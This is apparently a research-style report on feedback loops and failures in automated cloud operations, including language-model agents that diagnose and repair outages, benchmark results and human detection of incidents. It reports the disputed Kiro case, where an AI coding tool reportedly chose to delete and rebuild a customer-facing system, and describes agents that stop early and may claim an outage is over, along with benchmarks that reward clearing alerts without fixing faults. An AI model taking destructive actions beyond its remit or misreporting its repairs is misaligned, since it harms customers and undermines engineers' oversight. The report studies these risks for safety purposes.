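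Kubernetes combines these limits so that it adds copies quickly and removes them slowly, and it removes none if some measurements are missing. The gaming company's repaired cluster manager delayed its sleep commands for a similar reason, since running too many servers usually does less harm than running too few. This approach would be wrong for a program whose extra copies could overload a shared database.

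### Conflicts that separate checks miss

Giving one controller sole control of equipment is harder when several controllers need it for different purposes. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews research on mobile networks run by AI controllers, from narrow prediction programs to language-model agents. In an invented example from the paper, an energy-saving controller detects little traffic and decides to switch off a radio carrier, one of the frequency channels that carry calls and data. A capacity controller then predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. Each decision makes sense for its controller's purpose and would pass a check of that controller alone.

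An approval can go out of date before it is acted on. The controller's decision to switch off the carrier was sound until the forecast changed, and Amazon's delayed Enactor applied a plan that was already out of date.

Belter and Głąbowski propose a separate software layer between the controllers and the network. Each decision would arrive with a record of the conditions it relies on, such as low traffic and no other controller needing the carrier. Just before the action, the layer would check those conditions again and compare the action with what other controllers are doing. It could then accept, change, delay or reject the action, or reverse one already taken. In the example, it would lower the carrier's power instead of switching it off, which saves some energy and keeps the carrier ready for the extra traffic.

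An AI controller may not be able to reliably explain why it chose an action. The layer would therefore record the state of the network at the time of the decision and, without further information, treat the decision as valid only while those conditions lasted. This is cautious, but it could block many harmless actions in a busy network.

The checks also take time. In the mobile networks the review discusses, the faster controllers work on cycles of 10 milliseconds to one second. If a controller must act within 100 milliseconds and takes 60 to decide and another 20 to carry out the action, only 20 remain for the check. The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly as controllers are added, since 20 controllers form 190 pairs. Belter and Głąbowski suggest running simple checks before each action and the slower analysis in the background, with a map of which controllers share equipment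 to reduce the number of comparisons.

The layer would still miss any link that its designers left off the map, such as temperature in the overheating server cluster. It might also miss a single controller that repeated the same approved action, unless it counted the repetitions. Belter and Głąbowski present the design as a starting point and have not yet tested it in experiments. If time runs out during a conflict, the layer's default is to reject the lower-priority action and let the other proceed, which would make matters worse if the higher-priority controller was acting on a false reading.

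## Language-model agents that respond to outages

Engineers ended the outages at Amazon and GitHub by diagnosing the problem and changing the system by hand. Companies now give parts of that job to language-model agents. Most of the evidence about these agents comes from tests, because most published agents can't change a live service.

### What the agents may do

An agent that only reads logs and measurements can mislead an engineer, but it can't repeatedly restart a server. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies 22 published systems by what each did when its developers evaluated it. Fourteen gave advice, and six chose which records to examine but changed nothing. Only two, Nissist and Stratus, could change a running service, within preset limits.

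Nissist follows a company's troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its software supports and leaving the rest to the on-call engineer. Its developers tried it with 20 engineers on five incidents, while Stratus's results come from test systems. Zhao and colleagues found no controlled evidence that either system improves recovery in production. The only controlled evidence from production in their review is a 15-month record from Narya, an earlier system that takes a small set of preventive steps and does not use a language model.

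The audit covers research up to August 2026 and leaves out commercial products, some of which are advertised as doing more. In December 2026, NeuBird released an agent that acts as incident commander, the role of directing the response to an outage. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) quotes NeuBird's president as saying that the agent can install security patches within seconds, subject to the customer's approvals, but this is the company's own description rather than a test result.

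The engineers who run the servers for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, use a Kiro agent to investigate alarms but give it little freedom to make changes. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls (its requests to other programs) only read information, and that its access to the team's AWS accounts is read-only. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's answers were stalling partway through. Within 14 minutes the agent had posted a diagnosis, the evidence for it and a recommended next step, and the on-call engineer then decided what to do.

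Even an agent like this can cause trouble by filing duplicate reports. If ten copies investigate the same incident, each might report it to the team responsible for the underlying service. A shared record prevents this by letting only one copy file the report.

Anthropic also uses its Claude model to investigate failures in the system that builds and tests its software. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer asked why about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a new feature that morning.

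### Whether an agent should answer the alarm first

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should answer alarms before any person does. Companies set their alarms to ignore small changes because each alarm takes up an engineer's attention. Agents can look into alarms without interrupting an engineer, so Tane would run thousands of checks and have agents investigate changes as small as a slightly longer queue or a 3 per cent rise in response time. The agents would close false alarms with an explanation, investigate the real ones, and page an engineer only for problems they could not solve. Tane is building a company that sells such a product.

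Much of the proposal is cautious. Tane wants an investigation to end in a pull request that explains the cause, the fix and why the fix is safe, so that an engineer only has to approve or reject it. Waiting for approval would slow the agent to human speed and prevent a rapid feedback loop. But pull requests were among the services that failed in GitHub's August outage, so engineers may be unable to approve fixes this way during an outage.

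Tane's plan also allows an agent to fix some faults through automation instead of a pull request. More sensitive alarms then become a risk, because an agent that corrects every small change will often be correcting faults that would have passed on their own. Only investigating them would waste a little computing time.

A day later, Hochstein (2026) replied in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and their agents to fix many problems, but predicts that an incident will eventually be too complicated for the agents and that their attempted repairs will make it worse. People will join late and will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may even have to fight agents that keep repeating failed repairs, as the 737 MAX pilots fought MCAS.

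Tane and Hochstein disagree about whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond it. Tane assumes that it can and will then page a person. Hochstein doubts this, and adds that better models may be harder to predict, because the complexity that lets them handle more situations also makes their behaviour harder to reason about.

### Ninety failures on running services

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this disagreement. It contains 90 problems, each of which breaks a small working service, such as a hotel-booking site, while simulated customers use it. The agent can read measurements, logs and records of individual requests, and can run commands that change the system.

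For each problem, the agent submits a diagnosis and later reports that it has finished the repair. A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault began, what it was and what it affected. The agent passes with seven favourable answers. This grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program judges the repair without using alerts. It checks that the fault is gone and that the service is healthy, for example by measuring how many customer requests succeed.

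Clark and colleagues tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, along with Stratus, which they ran with two models. Each agent had three attempts at every problem, with a 30-minute limit. The researchers then repeated the tests with noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as the crash of another program. Two disturbances began every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes.

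| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without / with noise | Successful repair, without / with noise | Both in the same run, without / with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
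| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Diagnosis rates ranged from 38.1 to 72.6 per cent and repair rates from 40.4 to 78.5 per cent. The noise consisted only of transient faults, but it lowered the diagnosis rate in all four cases. The agents tended to treat the first plausible abnormality as the cause. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it did not fit the disturbance the agent was already investigating.

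In one problem, for example, the front end of an online shop lacked a required setting. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus decided that another part of the shop had too little memory and raised its limit, which did not fix the fault. An agent that is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to page a person, so this result favours Hochstein's view over Tane's.

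Even after a wrong diagnosis, between 22 and 62 per cent of the agents' repairs succeeded, depending on the agent and the noise. Sometimes the agent applied the usual remedy for a familiar symptom. In other runs, it detected that the fault was still there, revised its diagnosis and tried another repair.

These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. The test services are also small, with at most 40 parts, whereas big companies run thousands of services that depend on one another.

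### A retry storm that agents only half explained

One of the metastable failures in SREGym is a retry storm on the hotel-booking site. The researchers set a 50-millisecond time limit on connections between the site's parts and allowed 30 retries. They sent the site 3,000 requests a second, which left it working but vulnerable. When they briefly slowed its processors, the requests timed out and their senders repeated them all at once. The overload continued after the processors had returned to normal speed.

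The settings leave almost no margin. With 30 retries, one request can become 31, so 3,000 requests a second can become 93,000. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, the site would be safe from every shock only if it could handle 93,000 requests a second. If senders retry as soon as each time limit expires, all 31 attempts fit into about a second and a half, so even a short slowdown can trigger the full 31-fold increase.

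Clark and colleagues built each of their metastable problems by combining a harmful software setting, such as the retry rule, with a limit on computing resources that leaves the service too little spare capacity. The limit produces no error message, so an agent can find it only by checking the service's configuration. To repair the failure fully, an agent has to understand how the setting and the limit interact, remove the limit, and restart the service to clear the backlog.

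The agents reliably found the harmful setting but almost never the resource limit. In the one run where Codex found the limit, it dismissed the harmful setting as a side effect. No agent explained how the two interacted.

Agents sometimes ended the failure without knowing there was a feedback loop. They corrected the setting and restarted the affected parts, which broke the loop by clearing the repeated requests. Amazon's engineers also cleared repeated requests when they restarted the lease manager in October 2025.

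In other runs, the agent misdiagnosed the fault from the start. In one problem, the service spent too much time on garbage collection, the same routine memory clean-up that sustained Twitter's outage. The agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two parts of the service and concluded that someone had added an artificial delay to the network. It never looked at the garbage-collection setting. It proposed removing a network rule that did not exist and never restarted the service, so the loop continued.

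The metastable problems are among 13 that cover kinds of failure missing from earlier tests, such as faulty disks. Without noise, Claude Code repaired the fault in 74.4 per cent of runs on these 13 problems, but it both repaired the fault and diagnosed it correctly in only 28.2 per cent. The corresponding figures were 59.0 and 17.9 per cent for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, and 41.0 and 15.4 per cent for Codex. In production, an engineer who relies on an incorrect diagnosis may leave the service vulnerable to the next surge.

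### Repeated repairs, cleared alerts and early stopping

Repeated repair attempts in SREGym were often useful. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.88 repair attempts per problem when it had the right diagnosis and no noise, and 3.82 when its diagnosis was wrong. In the runs with a wrong diagnosis, it inspected the system about 17 times per attempt, so it was not simply repeating the same action. Its repairs succeeded in 62 per cent of those runs.

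The agents' choice of repair is more worrying, because between 29 and 40 per cent of the changes made by Claude Code and Codex used a command that restarts part of a service. Deliberate pauses made up only about 3 to 4 per cent of their tool calls. This does not prove they acted too soon, since one pause can be long, but an agent that often restarts parts of a service needs to wait for each restart to take effect.

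Some tests reward an agent for clearing an alert, even if the defect remains. ITBench, an earlier benchmark, has 18 repair problems. Clark and colleagues cite a finding by Stratus's developers that a simple program could "solve" eight of them by repeatedly restarting parts of the service, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place. The finding shows a flaw in the benchmark, not that a language-model agent chose this trick. Still, a company that picked an agent by its score on such a test could end up with one that is good at clearing alerts without fixing their causes.

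*MicroRemed* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses another narrow check. When the injected fault is an overloaded processor in one service, the program judges the repair only by that service's processor use. This identifies the fault accurately, but an agent could also lower processor use by stopping the service from receiving any work, which would leave customers no better off. GitHub's autoscaler had a similar limitation.

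Agents also stop too early. Codex's repair attempts in SREGym without noise took an average of 376 seconds, counting each run that hit the limit as 1,800 seconds. With that average, at most 21 per cent of runs can have hit the limit, but 36 per cent of the repairs failed. Codex must therefore have stopped with time left and the failure unrepaired in at least 15 per cent of runs. An agent that stops early is unlikely to sustain a loop, but it may tell an engineer that an outage is over when it isn't.

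### When the confirmation goes missing

An agent may also repeat an action because it received no confirmation that the action worked. Suppose it charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription, and the payment goes through but the network loses the confirmation. The agent gets an error, tries again and charges the customer a second time.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 12 tasks, including payments, database changes and cloud deployments, first normally and then with the confirmation missing. With a simple retry rule, 512 of 960 trials (53.33 per cent) produced a duplicate effect. In five of the tasks, nothing in the receiving system prevented duplicates, and every trial produced one.

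Two small Llama models carried out the tasks, but a fixed rule in the surrounding software controlled the retries, repeating a failed call up to three times with growing pauses. The results therefore measure the danger of giving an agent that rule, and are weak evidence of what a model would choose to do. Newer commercial models did no better overall under the same rule, with duplicates in 65.62 per cent of trials for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51.25 per cent for GLM-5.2.

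The danger of retrying depends on when the error occurs. When the connection failed before the action started, retrying caused no duplicates in any trial where the agent could otherwise complete the task. An agent that sees only "connection timed out" can't tell whether the action started.

The best remedy was to have the receiving system detect repeated requests. Each request has a label that stays the same when the agent resends it, and the system carries out only one request per label. When Sah and colleagues added this to all 12 tasks, the two commercial models produced no duplicates and recovered in 97.24 per cent of the trials they could complete without a fault. When every request had a label but only three receiving systems could use the labels, the models recovered in 33.20 per cent.

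Another remedy is for the agent to check whether the action has already happened before trying again. On four tasks where the confirmation was lost, this raised recovery from 43.13 to 75.00 per cent. It helped much less when the fault occurred halfway through an action, because the agent might see the half-finished work but have no way to complete or remove it.

How an operator words a command also affects whether repeating it changes the result. "Add five servers" adds ten if an agent sends it twice, but "run 15 servers" has the same result however often the agent sends it. In some UndoBench tasks, repeated commands created no duplicates because they only overwrote the same value.

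These duplicates do not form a feedback loop, because the rule stops after three attempts and a duplicate does not cause the next error. In an overloaded system, a duplicate could cause one, which would lead to a retry storm.

### Undoing a repair that failed

Stratus's main safeguard is an undo rule. The agent makes a change and checks whether the service has recovered. If it hasn't, the agent reverses the change before trying another. This keeps failed repairs from adding to the original fault, and the service should end up no worse than it started. The rule would address part of Hochstein's scenario, in which people inherit a system that agents have changed many times.

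According to Zhao and colleagues, the guarantee holds only if nothing else changes the system while the agent is working, the undo actually restores the earlier state, and the risk the agent takes stays within a limit. Ordinary operations can easily break the first condition, since an autoscaler may add or remove servers at the same time.

Overload can violate the condition about undoing changes. Suppose that, in the earlier retry example, an agent's repair accidentally cuts the model server's capacity from 35 requests per step to five. After ten steps the queue is as long as it was after the unsafe surge, so the retry storm continues and the service keeps failing even after the agent restores every setting.

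The agent also has to let a repair take effect before judging whether it worked. Otherwise it may cancel new servers before they have started and then order them again, much as the gaming company's cluster manager did.

Evidence for the rule is mixed. Clark and colleagues credit it for Stratus's repair rate of 78.5 per cent, the highest in SREGym. But Claude Code reached 75.6 per cent with the same model and without the rule. With noise, Claude Code was ahead by 15 points, and Stratus often ran out of time.

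### A short list of permitted repairs

An operator can stop the agent from attempting bad repairs instead of undoing them afterward. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) gives agents a list of seven actions. They can restart a service, move traffic away from it or back to it, cut off an unstable dependency, limit the rate of requests, change the number of copies, or restore an earlier configuration. Each action has a rule for what to do if it fails. For example, adding three copies can be undone by removing three, while moving traffic away requires a later step to bring it back.

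The system first uses records of recent requests to work out which services depend on the faulty one. One agent diagnoses the problem without changing anything, and another writes a repair plan from the seven actions. A small conventional program checks that the plan stays within the affected services, does not clash with another repair and keeps to limits on how often actions may run. The program can send a plan back with a reason, and the agent that wrote it has three chances to fix it. Another agent reviews the plan, and the conventional program then carries it out, recording each step so that it can reverse the plan if something fails.

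These restrictions matter because restarting one service can affect many services. In data from Alibaba, a restart affected eight services in the typical case and 177 in the worst.

Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it made the service more than 10 per cent slower or less reliable for over 30 seconds. In simulation, agents with unrestricted commands caused harm in 77 per cent of incidents. Limiting agents to a list of permitted commands cut this to 24 per cent, and adding a reviewing agent cut it to 4 per cent. On running test services, unrestricted agents caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents, while agents limited to the list caused none in 30. With so few trials, the true rate for the limited agents could still be as high as 12 per cent.

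The agents used GPT-4, a much older model, so a newer one might do less harm with unrestricted commands. The tests also ran at only about 30 requests a second, a hundredth of the load in SREGym's retry storm, so they provide little evidence of how the list would work in an overload.

The agents took about 13 seconds to diagnose, plan and review. Kubernetes' built-in automatic restarts were faster and could revive some services in ten seconds without an agent. A language-model agent is therefore slower than a relay or an autoscaler, but it can still act too fast for the system it controls. If new servers take a minute to start, it could make four more decisions before the first one has any effect.

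### Waiting for the signal to persist

An agent can also avoid reacting to brief disturbances by waiting for several bad readings in a row. *ResonAct* (Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a program that monitors groups of language-model agents doing office work, such as processing sales orders. The program checks for problems like failing tools and agents repeating the same steps, and it sends the agents corrective advice if a problem appears in a set number of consecutive checks. A higher number prevents more false alarms but delays the response.

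Operators could apply the same rule to servers, but the agent would have to wait longer than the disturbance lasts. The noise in SREGym lasts two minutes. If an agent checks every 15 seconds and acts after three bad readings, it acts within 45 seconds and mistakes the noise for a fault. If it waited for ten bad readings, which span 135 seconds, it would ignore any single two-minute disturbance.

Waiting does not help if the reading stays wrong, as on the 737 MAX. It is also unsuitable for a retry storm, because the queue can grow past the point of recovery during a two-minute wait. In tests by Chintada and colleagues, persistence did not prevent all false alarms. With one small model, the program flagged 73 per cent of healthy runs as failures.

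As with the repaired cluster manager, a practical compromise is to delay only the steps that remove capacity, such as restarts.

### The Kiro outage of December 2025

In at least one reported case, an AI agent with permission to change a live service contributed to an outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report citing four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, and the tool had the same permissions as they did.

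Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error. It said an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one region. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the AI tools' involvement a coincidence and said that Kiro by default asks for permission before acting. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

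The two accounts of the December outage are partly compatible. If the Financial Times is right that the tool chose a deletion, excessive permissions explain why that was possible but not why the tool chose it. Amazon is correct that a person with the same permissions could have done as much damage, but neither side has published enough to show whether a person would have made the same choice.

On either account, this was a single destructive action, not a feedback loop. Amazon has since required a colleague to review access to production systems. This is a sensible protection against a deletion, because a reviewer can see the danger in a single request, but it protects less well against a loop, whose steps may each look harmless. Bindschaedler's list would also have blocked the deletion, because it is not one of the seven actions the list allows.

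There were later reports that AI-written code had caused outages in Amazon's online store. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that AI had not caused it.

None of these accounts describes a language-model agent sustaining a feedback loop in production. Hochstein predicts such an incident but cites no past example, and the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited include none. The lack of examples is weak evidence that the agents are safe, because most of the audited systems could not change anything. Companies may also have had such incidents without publishing them.

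## Do people notice loops that automated checks miss?

Hochstein expects engineers to take over when agents' repairs make an outage worse, but this will help only if someone notices the loop in time to stop it. The record so far is mixed. Engineers ended all three of Amazon's failures in October 2025, and one of the three 737 MAX crews landed safely. But operators in Spain had no time to act, and in the flash crash a program halted trading sooner than any person could have.

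People might do better than automated checks for several reasons. Some involve abilities that programs may lack altogether, while others apply only to the checks companies run today, which engineers could improve.

### Counting, sensors and goals

A check that evaluates each restart separately will approve the fifth just as it did the first, while an engineer would probably start to question the repetition. But an automated rule can also count restarts. Blocking a server's fourth restart within an hour would end the loop, and the rule would work equally well at night.

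Existing monitors could easily do the arithmetic needed to detect a loop. In *Towards Automated Monitor Configuration for Cloud Services*, Bastos, Parayil and colleagues (2026) examined about 60,000 monitors at Microsoft and found that about 83 per cent of the monitors' formulas take a count, a sum or an average. Knowing in advance what to count is harder. Microsoft's engineers often add monitors in response to incidents, so a vital one may be missing until an incident shows the need for it.

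A rule can also miss a loop because it counts the wrong thing. A limit on restarts would not have caught the loop at the gaming company, where the cluster manager sent sleep and wake commands. A language-model agent might restart a service, then move its traffic, then give it more memory, without ever repeating an action. A broader rule could count how often the same alarm returns after any kind of repair. But it would interrupt some useful work, because agents in the SREGym tests often fixed a fault after several failed attempts.

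People have trouble with slow loops as well as fast ones. If a server crashes every 12 minutes, an engineer on an eight-hour shift could see about 40 crashes and spot the pattern. When the crashes are 12 hours apart, an engineer sees at most one per shift, and nobody notices the pattern without reading back through the records. A program with a month of logs would find it easily. People are therefore best placed to catch loops that repeat several times in a shift but slowly enough to give them time to think.

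A check can also miss a loop because it shares the agent's sensor or goal. This is a design fault, which Boeing corrected on the 737 MAX by comparing two sensors. People often depend on shared readings too, as Lion Air 610's crew and their air traffic controller did for the aircraft's altitude.

Customers have an independent view because they use the service. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a faulty processor can make a language model produce gibberish. The request finishes without an error, so a monitor that counts errors misses the problem, but a customer sees it immediately. A program could send test questions and check the answers, but it would cover only the questions its designers chose. Customers can report the fault, but they can't stop it.

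Questioning the goal seems more distinctively human. A fixed rule for clearing alerts can't detect when clearing them does no good. Its designers can add a second check with a different goal, such as raising the share of customers' requests that succeed, but they first have to suspect that the original goal is flawed.

An operator can also ask someone outside the system for help, as Lion Air's earlier crew did with the off-duty pilot. People don't always do this. *An Intelligent Framework for Timely, Accurate, and Comprehensive Cloud Incident Detection*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes a fault at Microsoft in which an address service kept sending requests to servers that the company had retired, which slightly affected several services. Li and colleagues say that engineers working separately on each service would have considered the problem minor. Software that links related alarms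 found the group of servers the affected services shared, and Microsoft called in its engineers. This is a useful counterexample, but Li and colleagues helped build the software, and they compare it with their own account of what engineers would otherwise have done.

Switching automation off requires the authority to do so. Amazon left that decision to its engineers, while the futures exchange gave a program the power to halt trading. Judging when it is safe to switch automation off is harder, because the service loses whatever protection the automation gave.

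The argument for relying on people is strongest for loops that nobody foresaw. A fixed rule can only look for a pattern someone has already thought of, whereas an engineer can recognise a new one during an outage. People's advantage should shrink for familiar loops as engineers add checks for them.

### Who finds cloud incidents

The best figures on who finds problems come from Microsoft's internal records. They cover all kinds of incidents, not only loops, and the monitors involved are mostly conventional programs that raise an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit. Chen and colleagues describe one that does so if more than 4 per cent of a service's calls to other services fail within an hour. A loop that kept the failure rate at 3 per cent would not trigger it, but a lower limit would probably cause more false alarms.

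In *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (2023), Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues found that monitors detected 96.7 per cent of incidents at 306 Microsoft services in 2022. Reports of the rest came from customers, engineers or unknown sources.

Chen and colleagues found that people played a larger role. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 and compared them with the same number at other Microsoft services.

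| Services | Incidents found by monitors | Incidents found by people | False alarms among monitors' reports | False alarms among people's reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI | 61.7% | 38.3% | 11.0% | 6.6% |
| Other | 86.3% | 13.7% | 3.8% | 4.8% |

People found almost three times as large a share of incidents at the AI services as at the other services. One reason is that the AI services had less developed monitoring. For every 100 incidents that monitors found, the AI services had about 26 different monitors and the other services about 74. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. People also raised fewer false alarms than monitors did at the AI services, but slightly more at the other services. This suggests that much of people's advantage came from immature automated checks, though a model's bad answers may remain hard for a program to detect.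 The study covers failures in AI services, not AI agents that repair them.

All these figures may overstate the monitors' share, because one fault can trigger several monitors. Suppose one fault triggers monitors at five services, each service opens an incident, and a customer reports a second fault. Monitors then account for five of the six incidents but detected only one of the two faults.

Monitors look less reliable in a smaller study of serious incidents. *How to Fight Production Incidents* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, covers failures in Microsoft Teams, a messaging and meeting service. According to the transcript of a talk of the same name by Satarin (2023), the study included 152 incidents from May 2021 to May 2022 and classed detection as "not failed" in 52.0 per cent of them. Satarin was unsure what this category meant, so the figure is not directly comparable with the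 96.7 per cent. A sample of serious incidents should also include more missed warnings, since late detection gives a fault time to do more damage.

Monitoring missed 27.7 per cent of the Teams incidents because a monitor had a bug, nobody had set one up, or the service did not collect the necessary data. The researchers concluded that monitoring could not have detected the problem in only 4.6 per cent of incidents, or about seven. Engineers could therefore close most of the known gaps.

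Ganatra and colleagues reached a similar result from 579 repairs made after monitors missed an incident or were slow to detect it. In 40 per cent of the repairs, the data already existed but no monitor was using it. Of the new monitors engineers added, 45 per cent checked for behaviour specific to one service, which a general rule might not have covered. The sample includes only repairs that engineers completed in code, so it can't show how many gaps were impossible to close with a program.

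People also tended to report problems late. Incidents reported by customers took on average 10.7 times as long to detect as those found by monitors, and incidents reported by engineers took almost ten times as long. The comparison is unfair to people because they get the incidents that monitors missed, which may be harder to detect.

People do not always act on a correct alarm. Ganatra and colleagues found many outages that had begun with a less serious alarm, where the engineer on call had too little information about why it had gone off and did not resolve the problem. At a few services, engineers investigated fewer than a tenth of the alarms from more than half of the monitors. People who receive so many unhelpful alarms could easily overlook one that signals a loop.

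These studies record who first reported that something was wrong, but not who realised that the system's own reaction was sustaining the fault, so they test only part of the claim. When an automated alarm alerts an engineer who then recognises the loop, as happened at Amazon, these studies would count the incident as detected by the monitor.

### Rescues that leave no report

Public incident reports seem to show that people are essential. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 such reports, for terms such as "automated", "self-healing" and "retry storm". The search found 459 reports, and Nash kept 189 after reading and classifying them. People had to intervene in 75 per cent of these incidents.

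This figure comes from published incidents, and companies have little reason to publish one that a program ended within seconds. Let h be the share of all such incidents in which people had to intervene. Let r be how many times likelier a company is to publish an incident if people had to intervene. Then

share of published incidents with human intervention = hr / (hr + 1 − h)

A published share of 75 per cent is consistent with very different true shares.

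| True share in which people intervened | How many times likelier publication must be |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 9 |
| 10% | 27 |

Nobody has measured r. It could be 27 if most automatic rescues cause no visible outage, but the table can't show which row is right. Nash's sample also covers many kinds of automation, and most of the incidents may not have involved a loop.

Other evidence confirms that public records are incomplete. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared companies' own status pages with a website where users report outages. Users' reports matched two of the four major failures that AWS announced. With minor failures included, the two records had little in common. The paper notes that cloud companies rarely publish all their failures.

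Internal records include more of the incidents that ended on their own. Among the serious AI-service incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, 19.7 per cent ended this way, for example because programs waited longer between retries. In the Teams study, the figure was 7.9 per cent. Not all of these incidents were loops, and even internal records may omit a loop that a limit stopped before anyone opened an incident.

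Public reports can also undercount the loops that people catch. An engineer who spots a script restarting servers and quietly turns it off leaves no public report. A slow loop that neither people nor programs notice also goes unreported. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, recommends that companies count near misses as well as incidents, but admits that a near miss is hard to define. To compare people with automated checks, a company would have to log every time a limit stopped an agent and every time an engineer did, and then work out which of those cases were loops.

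Missing reports could also distort tests of language-model agents. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a set of problems for such agents, draws on 950 published incidents, 429 of them from Atlassian, a software company. Real failures have an advantage over invented ones, but an agent that learned from these would see many cases in which automation failed and few in which it worked. It might then learn to override a limit that should have stayed in place.

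### Skills that fade from disuse

Automation can also make people worse at monitoring it. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that an operator of an automated system has to check that it is working and may have to take over when it isn't. Taking over requires practice in controlling the system by hand, and finding the fault requires understanding how the system works. If the automation does nearly everything, the operator gets little practice at either.

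Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from watching a system to controlling it, and that their physical skills deteriorate without use. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) infers from Bainbridge's argument that an unskilled supervisor would not know what to look for. An engineer who doesn't know how long a restart should take to have an effect can't easily tell whether a second restart is a reasonable next step or the start of a loop.

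Experiments support part of this argument. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency, meaning checking automation too little because it usually works. They found that it occurs mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. On-call engineers and pilots often handle several tasks at once, so they are at risk of it.

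*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance, but when the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse and were less aware of what was happening. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to helping choose an action.

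That boundary is relevant to language-model agents, although the experiments predate them. The agent that investigates alarms for Amazon's Kiro team has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, but it already crosses the boundary because it recommends a next step to the engineer. A read-only agent can't run a destructive loop by itself, but an engineer used to accepting its advice might carry out the same failed repair several times on its recommendation.

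None of this research compares people with automated checks on the same loop. It does suggest that companies can't depend on people as a last resort while giving them less and less to do. Regular practice with the automation switched off would help preserve their skills, though work would be slower during the exercise.

### A language model as the observer

A language model could in principle watch for loops that nobody has written a rule for. Palcuie, who helps keep Anthropic's Claude models running, uses Claude for a related job, investigating the models' failures. In *Can Claude Fix Itself*, he calls it superhuman at gathering evidence because it can search many logs at once and never gets bored.

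On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a rise in server errors. Claude traced the errors to requests with exactly 22 images, which about 200 accounts had started sending at roughly the same time. It then found about 4,000 accounts created in a similar way, most of them unused, and concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie says he would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug. The example weakens the claim that only people can question the problem they have been given.

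Claude did much worse at telling causes from effects. When a language model answers, it saves some of its work on the prompt in a cache to avoid repeating it for every new word. If the servers lose this cache, they have to process many prompts again, which can take more computing power than they have. Palcuie's graphs of these failures show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear, and then both falling together. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had risen and the company needed more servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. He says written instructions could fix this mistake, but Claude would still confuse correlation with cause in other situations.

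An observer that makes this mistake could overlook a retry storm, in which the failure causes the rise in requests. Palcuie does not explain why requests doubled in his cases, but a test can separate new demand from repeats. Suppose a service that normally receives 1,000 requests a second now receives 2,000, and clients keep the same label on a request when they resend it. Finding 2,000 different labels would mean that demand has doubled, while finding 1,000 would mean that each request is arriving twice. A conventional program could run this test, but a person or the model would first have to think of retries.

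Palcuie's account comes from one engineer, and newer models may make the mistake less often. But it fits the SREGym tests, in which agents tended to settle on the first plausible cause. QCon London's summary of the talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself* (2026), says the model sometimes finds a problem faster than an engineer and sometimes seems like "an overconfident junior".

A person may not catch the model's mistakes. Palcuie warns that a new engineer would immediately accept Claude's explanation about capacity. Nolan (2023), in slides for a conference of reliability engineers, cites research showing that a specific recommendation makes people less able to think of other explanations. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent people from following faulty advice from decision aids. An engineer could write down a first guess before reading the model's diagnosis,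 which would keep their judgment somewhat independent but take time during an outage.

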